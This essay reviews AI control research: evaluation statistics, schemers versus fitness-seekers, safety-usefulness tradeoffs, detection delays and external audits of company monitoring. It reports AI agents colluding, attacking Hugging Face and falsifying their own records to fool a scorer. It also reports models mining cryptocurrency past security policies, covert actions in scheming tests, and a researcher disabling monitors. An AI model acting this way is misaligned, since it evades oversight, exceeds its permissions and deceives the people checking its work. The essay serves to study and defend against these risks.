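If n trials produce no failures, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With about 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, if the model attacked every time and nobody reacted. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

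This calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the trials. A schemer can undermine that assumption by waiting for an unusual opportunity, whereas a lightbulb doesn't choose when to fail. If the safeguards have a weakness that appears on one task in 10,000, there is about a 3% chance that 300 randomly chosen tasks will include one with the weakness. The model could behave perfectly on the others and attack when the weakness appears. A red team can find rare openings and tell the model to wait for them, but only if the test contains them.

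How much a 1% failure rate matters also depends on what the company does after it catches an attack. Redwood Research counts catching an attack as a success because it expects a company with clear evidence of scheming to be far more likely to shut the model down. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding and is otherwise caught. If the company shuts the model down the first time it catches an attack, the model gets only one attempt, so the total risk stays at 1% even over a million uses. If the company dismisses each attack as a glitch and keeps using the model, the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

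If a control evaluation puts the probability of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood thinks the actual probability is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation may have gone wrong. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it attributes most of the uncertainty to possible flaws in the evaluation. Going from 300 clean trials to 3,000 would reduce the statistical upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% and would do little to rule out attacks that nobody had tried.

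The test can also underestimate how well the safeguards would work against the real model. The red team may have given the model a plan that it could never have thought of, or more coordination than its copies have. Nobody knows how large either error is, so a company can't assume that the two cancel out.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers have had similar trouble with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. In the best-known kind, a photograph looks unchanged to a person but the model misclassifies it. For years, researchers reported that their defences had survived the attacks they tried, and then other researchers broke them.

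In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all meant to withstand attackers who knew how they worked. Seven relied on an effect that hindered the usual attacks without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers designed new attacks that broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. The published scores may well have been accurate for the attacks the defenders had tried, but they had not tried hard enough to break their own work, and peer review hadn't made up for it.

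Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained instead, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, that most researchers allowed the attacker to change an image only by a tiny, precisely defined amount. This rule made results easy to compare, but few real attackers would have reason to follow it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Although the field had a clearly defined attacker and a test that defences often failed, it devoted much of its effort to an attacker that hardly anyone was likely to face.

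The next year, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, to design attacks against the particular defence, and to publish enough for others to try to break it. They also recommended counting an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. In the example of the three attacks, this would lower the score from 96% to 92% if each success came on a different task. Control researchers adopted the most important of these practices from the start, naming the adversary and having the red team adapt to the safeguards.

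Better standards did not solve the problem. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a decade of work made little progress even on the simple version, in which the attacker makes tiny changes to an image, and that language models make the problem harder. A harmful answer is harder to define than a wrong label, and an attacker can write any text instead of making only small changes. The automatic attacks that worked well on images are also much weaker on text, so researchers often depend on skilled people, whose work is expensive and hard to repeat.

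Control avoids some of these difficulties. It is easier to tell whether a model has copied itself to an outside server than whether an answer is harmful. The defender is also better placed than the designer of an image classifier, whose attackers can often practise in private as many times as they like. A schemer inside a company may have to succeed at the first attempt, under monitoring, and on tasks the company has chosen. The history of adversarial examples therefore probably overstates how often real schemers would succeed. It is more useful for judging how far to trust the first published score for a new safeguard, because control researchers also rely on human ingenuity to find the best attack.

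### Does the adversary resemble today's models?

Gilmer and colleagues' complaint may also apply to control. The adversary in control research has a long-term aim that all its copies share, and researchers have little evidence that any existing model is like that.

The most suggestive evidence comes from artificial tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a joint project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found problematic behaviour in several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the researchers had built the situations for the study, and covert action was only a proxy for scheming. A model may hide something to finish its current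 task without planning to gain power later.

Ordinary use has produced even less. OpenAI monitors the AI coding agents used inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the system had covered tens of millions of pieces of work after five months and found no real case at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. *ControlConf 2026* reports that the company saw misbehaviour but no scheming.

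This is good evidence that scheming is not both common and obvious, but weaker evidence that it is absent, because OpenAI's monitors are themselves advanced models and a good schemer would try to hide from them. The monitors caught everything employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice clumsy cases.

Some control researchers have therefore turned to another kind of adversary, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls a "fitness-seeker". This is an AI that mostly wants to do well by whatever measure its training or evaluation applies. It may want a high score on the current task, or for the company to keep using it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current models often cheat on tests or play down problems in their work, and says their misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

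Mallen considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in three ways. Humans can often give them what they want without giving up much. One copy has no obvious reason to help another, since it gains nothing from the other's score. And they tend to misbehave noticeably, because an AI that cares only about the current task can't wait years for a better opportunity.

A much larger incident, in July 2026, can be compared with both adversaries. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI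 models and datasets.

METR judged that the agents were mainly interested in understanding the scorer, the program that marked their work, and less in stealing answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them as intended, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully by handing in what they had.

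These agents' motives looked more like those of Mallen's fitness-seekers than those of schemers. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. But in every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents also didn't hide their reasoning, whereas a careful schemer would.

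Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to gain information for the others, and METR found that the group's progress often depended on these experiments. Of the 533 agents already active on their main message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Coordination between copies is among the least plausible-sounding abilities that control researchers give their adversary. Here, hundreds of agents developed a rough version of it without sharing any long-term aim that METR could identify.

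METR's conclusions about motives have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading. One of the three was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped found the control agenda, so the investigation was not independent of control's proponents. The investigators could not question the main model involved. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

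Testing against schemers would still be useful if most misaligned models turn out to be fitness-seekers, because safeguards that can stop a patient, united and well-informed enemy should also stop an impatient and disorganised one. The precaution could still be necessary despite the absence of scheming in 2026, since nearly all the main speakers at ControlConf thought most of the risk lies in the future.

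Redwood Research concedes that against fitness-seekers, control "doesn't squarely target where the danger is". Mallen expects fitness-seekers to do their earliest damage by producing slop, work that looks sound but does not solve the problem, because they make an effort only where somebody might check. Safeguards against sabotage do little to prevent this. He also thinks their motives could change during use, for instance if one copy adopts a more ambitious goal and passes it on to others. They become likely to seize power only when they are too capable for control to be reliable.

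The worst-case assumption can also make researchers undervalue an inexpensive safeguard, which is to have one copy of a model monitor another. Two schemers might cover for each other, but a monitor that cares only about its own score has no obvious reason to protect another copy. Mallen proposes gentler tests, in which the red team controls only part of what the model does. The Hugging Face agents, which took risks for one another, are a reason to be careful with this idea. A company that relied on such a test would also have to show that its model's copies don't share a goal, which would again require judging their motives.

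## The trade-off between safety and usefulness as a measure

A safeguard that blocked everything a model did would pass any control evaluation, but the company would have no reason to run the model. Control researchers therefore report two numbers for each set of safeguards, one for safety and one for usefulness. A new method is an improvement if it increases one without reducing the other.

The idea of this trade-off predates AI control. The essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* argued that if people can't always build systems that are both efficient and safe, users will have to give up some of one to get the other. Control researchers added a way to measure both sides of the trade-off in the same experiment.

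### What the two numbers mean

Shlegeris set out three ways of defining the terms in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The definition used in control research depends on whether the model is scheming:

safety = expected utility if the model is scheming

usefulness = expected utility if the model is not scheming

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In practice, researchers use a simpler measure of safety, the probability that a scheming model does not cause a catastrophe. Shlegeris points out that this shortcut assumes the risk of catastrophe outweighs everything else a scheming model might do, including any good work.

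Usefulness also needs a scale. One Redwood study assigned 0% to a weaker model that the company already trusted and 100% to the strong model working honestly. A score of 60% means that the company gets 60% of the benefit of using an honest strong model instead of the weaker one. The company can always fall back on the weaker model, which is very safe if the trust is justified but scores 0%.

Shlegeris's second definition measures both safety and usefulness as chances of avoiding a catastrophe. Safety is the chance that the company's own AI doesn't cause one through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that other people don't cause one. This suits a company that wants powerful AI mainly because it fears what a careless rival would do with it. Both numbers have the same unit, so a company that cares only about the total risk should be willing to trade one point of usefulness for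 one point of safety. But a red team can't measure either number, because safety in this sense depends on how likely the model is to scheme, and usefulness depends on what rivals and governments do.

Under the remaining definition, usefulness is the company's rate of progress relative to the rate it would achieve if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A safeguard might delay the company as much as slowing all its staff and computers by 20%. A year's work would then take 15 months, and a company with a one-year lead over its rival would lose a quarter of that lead. Managers can plan with such a figure, but they need a separate model of how speed affects risk to estimate how much danger the lost three months add.

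The definition of the trade-off used in control research is the easiest to test because it leaves out the probability of scheming. Researchers measure safety using the red team's attacks and usefulness using a well-behaved model. Readers who disagree about how likely scheming is can therefore still use the same results.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has tested three sets of safeguards, with these invented results:

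| Option | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.80 |

B is both safer and more useful than C, so economists would say that B dominates C. A company that cares only about these two numbers should never choose C, whatever it believes about scheming. Choosing between A and B is harder because A is safer and B is more useful. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without losing on the other.

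To choose between them, the company needs an estimate of p, the probability that its model is scheming. It can then calculate

value = p × safety + (1 − p) × usefulness

If p is 0.1, A is worth about 0.64 and B is worth 0.86. If p is 0.9, A is slightly ahead, with 0.95 against 0.94. The two are equal when

0.04p = 0.25(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 0.86. So the company should prefer B unless it is at least 86% sure that its model is scheming.

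Few people would accept that advice if the catastrophe in question were an AI takeover. The formula gives this answer because it treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing all the model's useful work. It would be correct if both numbers really were expected utilities, measured in the same units. But the share of attacks that fail and the share of work that gets done are different things, and somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Let w be the number of times worse a catastrophe is than losing all the useful work:

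value = w × p × safety + (1 − p) × usefulness

B is now better than A only if p is below 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04w).

| How many times worse a catastrophe is (w) | B is better if the probability of scheming is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |

The test results are the same in every row, so the company can't use the control evaluation to decide which row to use. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems under human direction, argues that in high-risk settings the harm from losing control may far outweigh the harm from occasional interruptions. That is a reason to choose a large w, but it doesn't determine how large. A company that expected a reckless rival to overtake it would also count lost work as dangerous, which would be a reason to choose a smaller w.

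Researchers can still reject C without settling any of this, because C is worse than B in every row. But C's disadvantage in safety in this example is only one point. With 300 trials of each option, the margin of error on the difference would be more than three points, and researchers would need roughly 4,000 trials of each to distinguish a one-point gap from chance. C could also be the safer option if the red team missed a stronger attack on B than any it missed on C. The comparison is most trustworthy when equally skilled attackers have spent the same amount of time on both.

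### Better methods and bigger budgets

Shlegeris describes two ways to make such a company safer. Researchers can invent better safeguards, which moves the frontier outwards. For example, everyone would prefer an option with a safety of 0.97 and a usefulness of 0.85 to B. Or somebody can persuade the company to increase its "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. A company that will give up at most 0.20 can choose B but not A. If it raises that limit to 0.40, it can choose A.

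Whether a bigger safety budget is desirable depends on what the two axes measure. One commenter on the post observed that if both measure catastrophes, a reasonable company would already trade them one for one, and a bigger budget would then increase the total risk. People who want the budget to grow must believe that companies give too little weight to the danger from their own AI. The commenter thought this was true, but could imagine a company one day being so reluctant to hand work over to AI that outsiders concerned about catastrophe would urge it to accept more risk from its own systems.

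The frontier also moves as models improve. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on how the cost of safety changes with a technology's capability, predicts that the cost will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post worried that the frontier could shift sooner, because many monitors are themselves open to attack and models that become good at hacking could remove much of the benefit of cheap safeguards. A company that chose B for this year's model therefore can't assume that B will still score 0.95 for the next one.

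### Useful work from a misaligned model

Papers on control usually measure the usefulness of a model that behaves well. This leaves untested one of the main hopes for control, that making sabotage difficult enough would let a company get useful alignment research out of a fairly misaligned model, at least up to some level of ability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes this hope in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he calls control a second layer of defence in case researchers fail to solve alignment in time.

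A critic in the comments replied that most control research doesn't try to evaluate this. In a typical experiment, the blue team wins if it catches the red team, even if a misaligned model would then do no useful work. The company could retrain the model after catching it, but then it would mainly be using control to collect good training data, and its safety would again depend on alignment training. If it shut down every model it caught, it would eventually have to train an aligned one, or its tests would keep showing that its models were misaligned.

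The control side replied that this was mostly correct but overlooked how a schemer would behave. Redwood's experiments on high-stakes failures are about preventing a single disastrous act unrelated to the model's assigned work. In one study, the model was supposed to carry out command-line tasks, and the failure was downloading and installing malware. A schemer that attacks on one task in 10,000 can do the other 9,999 as well as an honest model would, so the two should be about equally useful.

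The critic thought this argument worked only if a company could recover from an attack reliably and with almost no disruption. The critic thought it more likely that the company would catch its model trying to copy itself out of the company a few weeks after starting to use it, and that several months of panic would follow. The company would publish its findings, and a White House adviser would accuse it of seeking regulation that favoured it. It would retrain the model, bring back the auditors who had missed the problem the first time, and add safeguards that made the model less useful, after which the whole cycle might start again.

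An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the company plans to use a model for 24 months under option B. The company catches an attack after one month, stops all work for six months, and runs the model for the remaining 17 with extra safeguards that lower its usefulness to 0.70. Average usefulness over the two years is 0.53, while a paper would have reported 0.85.

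Cody Rushing, a researcher on the control side of the exchange, accepted that the result depends on how well a company can prevent further attacks after seeing only a few. That ability also affects whether rare attacks are a good strategy for the schemer. But Rushing said that research on "diffuse" failures, where many small acts of sabotage add up to harm, does not have this problem. In that work, researchers train the model on its failures and measure how much good work they can get from a model that is trying to sabotage it.

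Researchers also have a practical reason to measure the usefulness of the well-behaved model. They usually have no real schemer to study, so they tell an ordinary model to attack and use the unaltered version to measure usefulness. If they measured the attacker's usefulness instead, the red team could push the score to zero by telling the attacker never to answer correctly. That score would reveal little, because a company would probably notice such a model and train the behaviour away.

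The critic is really objecting to the shortcut for safety. In the full definition, safety includes everything that happens if the model is scheming, so months of lost work would lower it. When researchers use the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead, catching a scheming model counts the same whether the company loses a week of work or a year. This hardly matters if scheming is rare, because the company will mostly be using honest models, and the usefulness score describes them well. But if most capable models scheme, the company will rarely have the kind of model the score describes. The usual frontier is least informative when alignment has failed, which is the case Hubinger's second layer of defence is meant for.

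### A number pursued for its own sake

Having a number to improve is part of control's appeal. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic complained that alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress, which makes it hard to bring in newcomers, tell which approaches are working and avoid relying on the opinions of a few leading figures. He wanted such a measure for alignment auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model, and noted that control was by design already closer to having one.

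Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the proposal. He argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of improving a score someone else designed. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought critics should say what was wrong with a particular measure, since some measures might be good.

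A writer using the name reinthal published *The Changing North Star of AI Control* in April 2026, after spending three months on a project that combined safeguards to improve the trade-off. The post compares the safety-usefulness frontier to reconstruction error, the score that interpretability researchers spent much of their effort trying to improve in sparse autoencoders. The writer worries that researchers can keep improving the frontier, and publishing the results, without getting much faster at catching a scheming model in real use.

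The comparison is only partly fair. Unlike a slightly lower reconstruction error, a rise in safety from 0.95 to 0.99 has an obvious practical meaning, because four out of five attacks that used to succeed now fail. The gain is real in the setting where the researchers measured it, but it is less certain to carry over to a company's own systems. Greenblatt similarly feared that the test cases in Marks's proposal would differ so much from the most worrying kinds of misalignment that better scores would not help much.

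It may also be better to look for large gains than small ones. Fabien Roger, commenting on the same proposal, expected most auditing methods to either work almost perfectly on a given test model or fail almost completely. He cared much less about moving from 50% to 60% than about finding tools that obviously help a lot. If the same is true of safeguards, researchers should not spend much time on differences like the one between B and C.

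A more general danger is that people sacrifice whatever they don't measure. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and more recently by Neth, in which optimising an incomplete measure drives the unmeasured goods to their minimum. The usual frontier leaves out, for example, how quickly a company responds to an attack.

### Time to detection

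Reinthal wants researchers to try to shorten the time a bad model can act. That includes the time before anyone notices an attack and the time between then and the company withdrawing the model. Reinthal expects the second delay to last weeks, while staff investigate, inform their superiors and wait for legal review. Reinthal would also like companies to intervene earlier, and the post gives the example of an incident that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported at the end of 2025. Models had bypassed security policies without being told to and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba discovered this during training, before release.

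To see why the delay matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model handles a million tasks a day and attacks on one in 10,000, or 100 times a day.

| Safeguards | Days until the company stops the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| B (safety 0.95) | 20 | 100 |
| A (safety 0.99) | 20 | 20 |
| B (safety 0.95) | 2 | 10 |

With a quick response, the weaker safeguards let through half as many attacks as the stronger ones do with a slow response. The weaker safeguards also allow more useful work until the company stops the model. A researcher who looked only at the frontier between safety and usefulness would miss this, because neither axis includes the company's delays.

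But this advantage depends on harm accumulating, as it would with stolen processor time. If a single successful attack is a catastrophe, a fast response can limit further attempts but can't undo the first one, which has a 5% chance of succeeding under B and a 1% chance under A. Average time to detection can also mislead, because it only includes attacks that someone eventually notices. A monitor that misses all the subtle ones could still have an excellent average. And a company could respond quickly by withdrawing its model at every alarm, but it would lose a lot of useful work if most alarms were false.

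The calculator that accompanies the post shows how much the two measures have in common. It compares the yearly cost of running a detection system with the damage that a model does before the company withdraws it. The user has to enter the amount of traffic, how often the model attacks, how well the monitors perform, how long detection takes, and the costs of analysts and damage. The default figures for the monitors come from published control experiments, so if those experiments overestimate safety, the estimated damage will be too low.

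One reader objected that control will mainly be useful against future models that scheme. Reinthal conceded that preparing for them had merit, and described the time until a company stops its model as an additional measure linked to the frontier. That is easier to defend than dropping the frontier. A company could report all three numbers, and its staff can practise stopping a model quickly in a drill, without a real schemer.

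Control's proponents have another answer to the worry about chasing scores. They distinguish between a score that guides research today and one that a company could measure on a dangerous system once it had one. They say control's advantage over alignment lies mostly in the second kind. On this view, a better frontier on a programming exercise does not by itself reduce risk.

### When the company has other people to satisfy

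Shlegeris himself has doubts about the trade-off as a measure, because companies may not choose their safeguards by weighing safety against usefulness. The trade-off best describes what he calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that shares the safety researcher's values and beliefs but can't slow down, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and would cause a disaster if it caught up. Such a company would adopt the safeguards that reduced risk most for each unit of usefulness lost.

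The trade-off can also describe a company that cares much less about safety, if the people pushing for safety choose the measures. Employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes concessions up to a certain limit. They would ask for the measures they thought would add the most safety within that limit, and as insiders they could check that the company had kept its promise.

The trade-off stops working as a measure when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm critics among its own staff will look for the least burdensome safeguards that calm them, whether or not these make its AI much safer. Outside risk assessors have to convince their own audience, so they will concentrate on the dangers they can justify to it, and the company will concentrate on the same ones. Legislators who require particular safeguards must choose them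 in advance and will favour those that outsiders can verify, and companies will then lobby to change the rules.

A legal limit on the total risk would avoid much of this. If a law capped the chance of AI takeover that a company could impose each year, each company would have reason to look for the least costly way to stay below the cap. Shlegeris thinks such a law is very unlikely to work this way. He expects companies to impose a risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it. Governments that agreed with him would take much more drastic action than setting a limit. So if a law does require companies to show that their risk is below some threshold, he expects to think that the threshold is acceptable but the risk assessment is wrong.

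Shlegeris therefore suggests that campaigners also consider political feasibility, or how much effort it would take to get a company to adopt a measure. This depends partly on how much the measure reduces usefulness, but also on whether outsiders can understand the request, which groups happen to like it and how easily anyone can check compliance. He thinks the situations where political feasibility matters are plausibly more important than those where the simple trade-off works.

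This is a change of emphasis for him. In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside*, he wrote that safety techniques a company can adopt on a small budget were an important part of the motivation for Redwood's work on control. He still thinks a few employees installing low-budget safeguards could prevent much harm, and for them the trade-off is crucial. But he now puts more weight on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices. He says that thinking like a company kept his proposals practical but may have led him to spend too much time on what people with little influence can do. Writing for Redwood Research, he has also said he is less enthusiastic than he was about worst-case assumptions in control research, mainly because he doubts that companies will produce clear arguments that their AIs pose no catastrophic risk. One of the main attractions of those assumptions was that they made such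 arguments easier.

Suppose that, in the invented example, option C requires a named employee to approve every sensitive action and keeps a record that an inspector can read, while B relies on private software that only the company can examine. B is better on both measures, so C is not on the frontier, but a regulator might well insist on C anyway. B's safety score of 0.95 assumes that the company runs the software exactly as it did in the test, and a company under commercial pressure might loosen the settings without telling anyone. If that lowered B's safety to 0.90, C would be the safer choice. Shlegeris recommends paying more attention to techniques that still work when the company using them is not sincerely trying to make them work. He says this is one reason he has favoured control, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment.

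## What being easy to judge has brought the agenda

If outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment, the agenda should have benefited by now. Researchers should know when they are making progress, and critics should be able to say exactly what they reject. Outsiders should be able to check companies' claims, and companies and governments should be more willing to take up the work. By late 2026 there was some evidence of all these benefits, but it is harder to show that they came from control being easier to evaluate.

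### Knowing what counts as progress

In 2026 a researcher argued on LessWrong that alignment deserves about eight times as much effort as control, but conceded that control is less confusing to work in. People disagree about why an AI would become misaligned, so a lot of alignment work misses the central problem. They agree much more about what a misaligned AI's attempt to seize power would look like, and therefore about which control work is reasonable.

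One commenter thought this advantage was large. The commenter said that nobody in AI safety can tell very well whether they are making progress, but that control researchers can tell better than alignment researchers. In the commenter's view, even interpretability researchers had done their most fruitful work when they borrowed control's approach and tried their techniques on models deliberately made to misbehave.

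The researcher who favoured alignment doubted that control's measurements were so much better. Red teams might fail to imagine some attacks, and future models might keep learning during use, which could make it easier for copies to conspire. Hiding a flaw in a programming exercise is also not much like running a secret group of AIs on a company's computers. On this view, experiments in both fields mainly help researchers think in more detail about which precautions are sensible, which may be more valuable than the measurements themselves.

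This view has some merit. Reinthal's argument for measuring response times, for example, came out of a project meant to improve the usual trade-off. The commenter replied that researchers can rerun the tests when it matters, but that is mainly a reason to expect good measurements later. If today's experiments are valuable mostly for the thinking they prompt, control's lead over alignment is smaller than its precise scores suggest. Control probably still leads, because a definite adversary is easier to think about carefully than misalignment in general.

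Control researchers also agree more about their tests than about the future they are preparing for. Two of them can agree that a safeguard has passed but disagree about whether the result will still be useful in two years. At the April conference, as *ControlConf 2026* reports, Aryan Bhatt warned that many current techniques will become obsolete or need substantial changes if companies can no longer read their models' reasoning. Jonathan Bostock wanted researchers to treat sets of safeguards as formal mathematical objects, because researchers who rely on intuition miss the subtle ways these sets fail.

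Clarity may even have made control look better than it is. Control's proponents explain well how it could help with AIs of limited strength. The researcher who favoured alignment pointed out that alignment methods could help in the same limited way, but that people often expect those methods to work on superintelligence too. One reader who had thought the field should focus mostly on control admitted to applying this double standard.

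### Critics who can be specific

The same exchange shows what a specific disagreement looks like. A commenter more favourable to control thought alignment should have perhaps three or four times as many people. One reason the commenter gave for the difference was that companies could probably prevent AIs from setting up secret operations on their computers. The researcher asked why that would be easier to prevent than other kinds of catastrophe. The commenter replied that it was not especially easy, and that the argument rested on control being fairly powerful in general. Within two messages they had found that their real disagreement was about how capable an AI the safeguards could contain.

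Other critics have been just as definite. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth rejects the premise that most of the danger comes from scheming by early systems. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had caused such serious problems that the company took it offline to build new safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for this and called control a fine extra layer of defence, but he did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He wrote that a company's approach can work if it uses such incidents to find the underlying problem, but that a company that patches each one separately is sitting on a time bomb.

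Some critics question whether control work is important, which even a well-run control evaluation cannot settle. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu, who works on ARC's research agenda, urged his colleagues to consider moving to control, which he called tractable and neglected. One reply noted that he had not called it important, and argued that work is close to useless if it does not address a bottleneck. Xu answered that in a project this uncertain, nobody can reliably tell in advance where the bottlenecks are.

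It is doubtful that much of this precision comes from control being well specified. Critics of sparse autoencoders were at least as precise once researchers had made definite claims about particular tasks. One objection to control is also rather vague. It starts from the fact that companies treat today's models as untrustworthy adversaries. Descriptions of this treatment enter the next models' training text, and those models may learn that an AI assistant is the sort of character that fights its overseers, then might behave that way if they got the chance.

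The researcher who favoured alignment raised this worry while admitting that it rested largely on "vibes". Control's defenders replied that a model so easily influenced would not be much use, that training fixes most of this behaviour directly, and that companies could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest with their models. Neither side had experimental evidence. Somebody could probably test the worry, for example by training two similar models, one with such text and one without. This would not be a control evaluation, because control evaluations test whether safeguards hold, not how they affect the model.

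### Outsiders inside the companies

A company has an interest in saying that its safeguards work. METR had access to several companies in 2026 and published the first of two similar exercises that March. In it, David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. According to *ControlConf 2026*, he had substantial access to staff and infrastructure.

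Rein played the AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that monitors able to see his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on models having to plan in writing. Redwood's worst-case adversary can plan without writing anything down, and Rein's results would be alarming if a model could do that. Bhatt's warning about losing access to models' reasoning therefore applies to METR's conclusion as well as to the safeguards. The exercise was still useful because it showed which assumption the company's safety depended on.

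METR also used Rein's results in a broader study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly did. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, this applied to minimal deployments and to all four companies. Attacking the safeguards can show what means and opportunity a model has, but METR had to rely on other evidence for motive. An outsider who wants to know the total risk therefore still has to ask whether the models have a motive, a question that control evaluations set aside.

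The second exercise took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, and could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, and OpenAI later said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

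OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information. Unlike evaluators in some earlier cases, METR and Redwood could not independently say what had been removed. Redwood's involvement raises the same doubt about independence as Greenblatt's in the Hugging Face investigation.

Companies also test their own models. Anthropic and Meta have included sabotage evaluations in recent system cards, the documents that describe a company's tests of a model. In these evaluations, the company gives an agent an ordinary task and a hidden one, then checks whether the agent can complete the hidden task without a monitor flagging it. The result is easy to understand, but readers have to trust that the company chose suitable tasks and a suitable monitor, and that it tried to get the agent's best performance.

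Anthropic has gone further by letting METR review its reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published METR's assessment alongside it. METR read an unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to part of that report, counts three separate threat models, of which misalignment is the most formal. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and its section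 on automated research in November (METR's publication list, 2026).

Outsiders can check a company's claims, at least when the company gives them access, but they may not be independent. After METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could redact what it disliked, and could refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models. METR has since become less dependent on free services, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a company can still refuse it access.

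Tanya Verma, a speaker at ControlConf, proposed a technical solution to part of this problem. Secure hardware would let outsiders run an auditing AI beside the company's model without seeing the company's work, and would prove that nobody had tampered with the auditing AI. That could reduce companies' fear of leaks, but they would still have to agree to install the hardware.

It is also unclear whether control's clarity gained evaluators their access. METR's deepest investigation at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examined how fast the company was improving its models, not its safeguards. METR could use data on training, computing power and unreleased systems. It concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, as the news site Infobae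 reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

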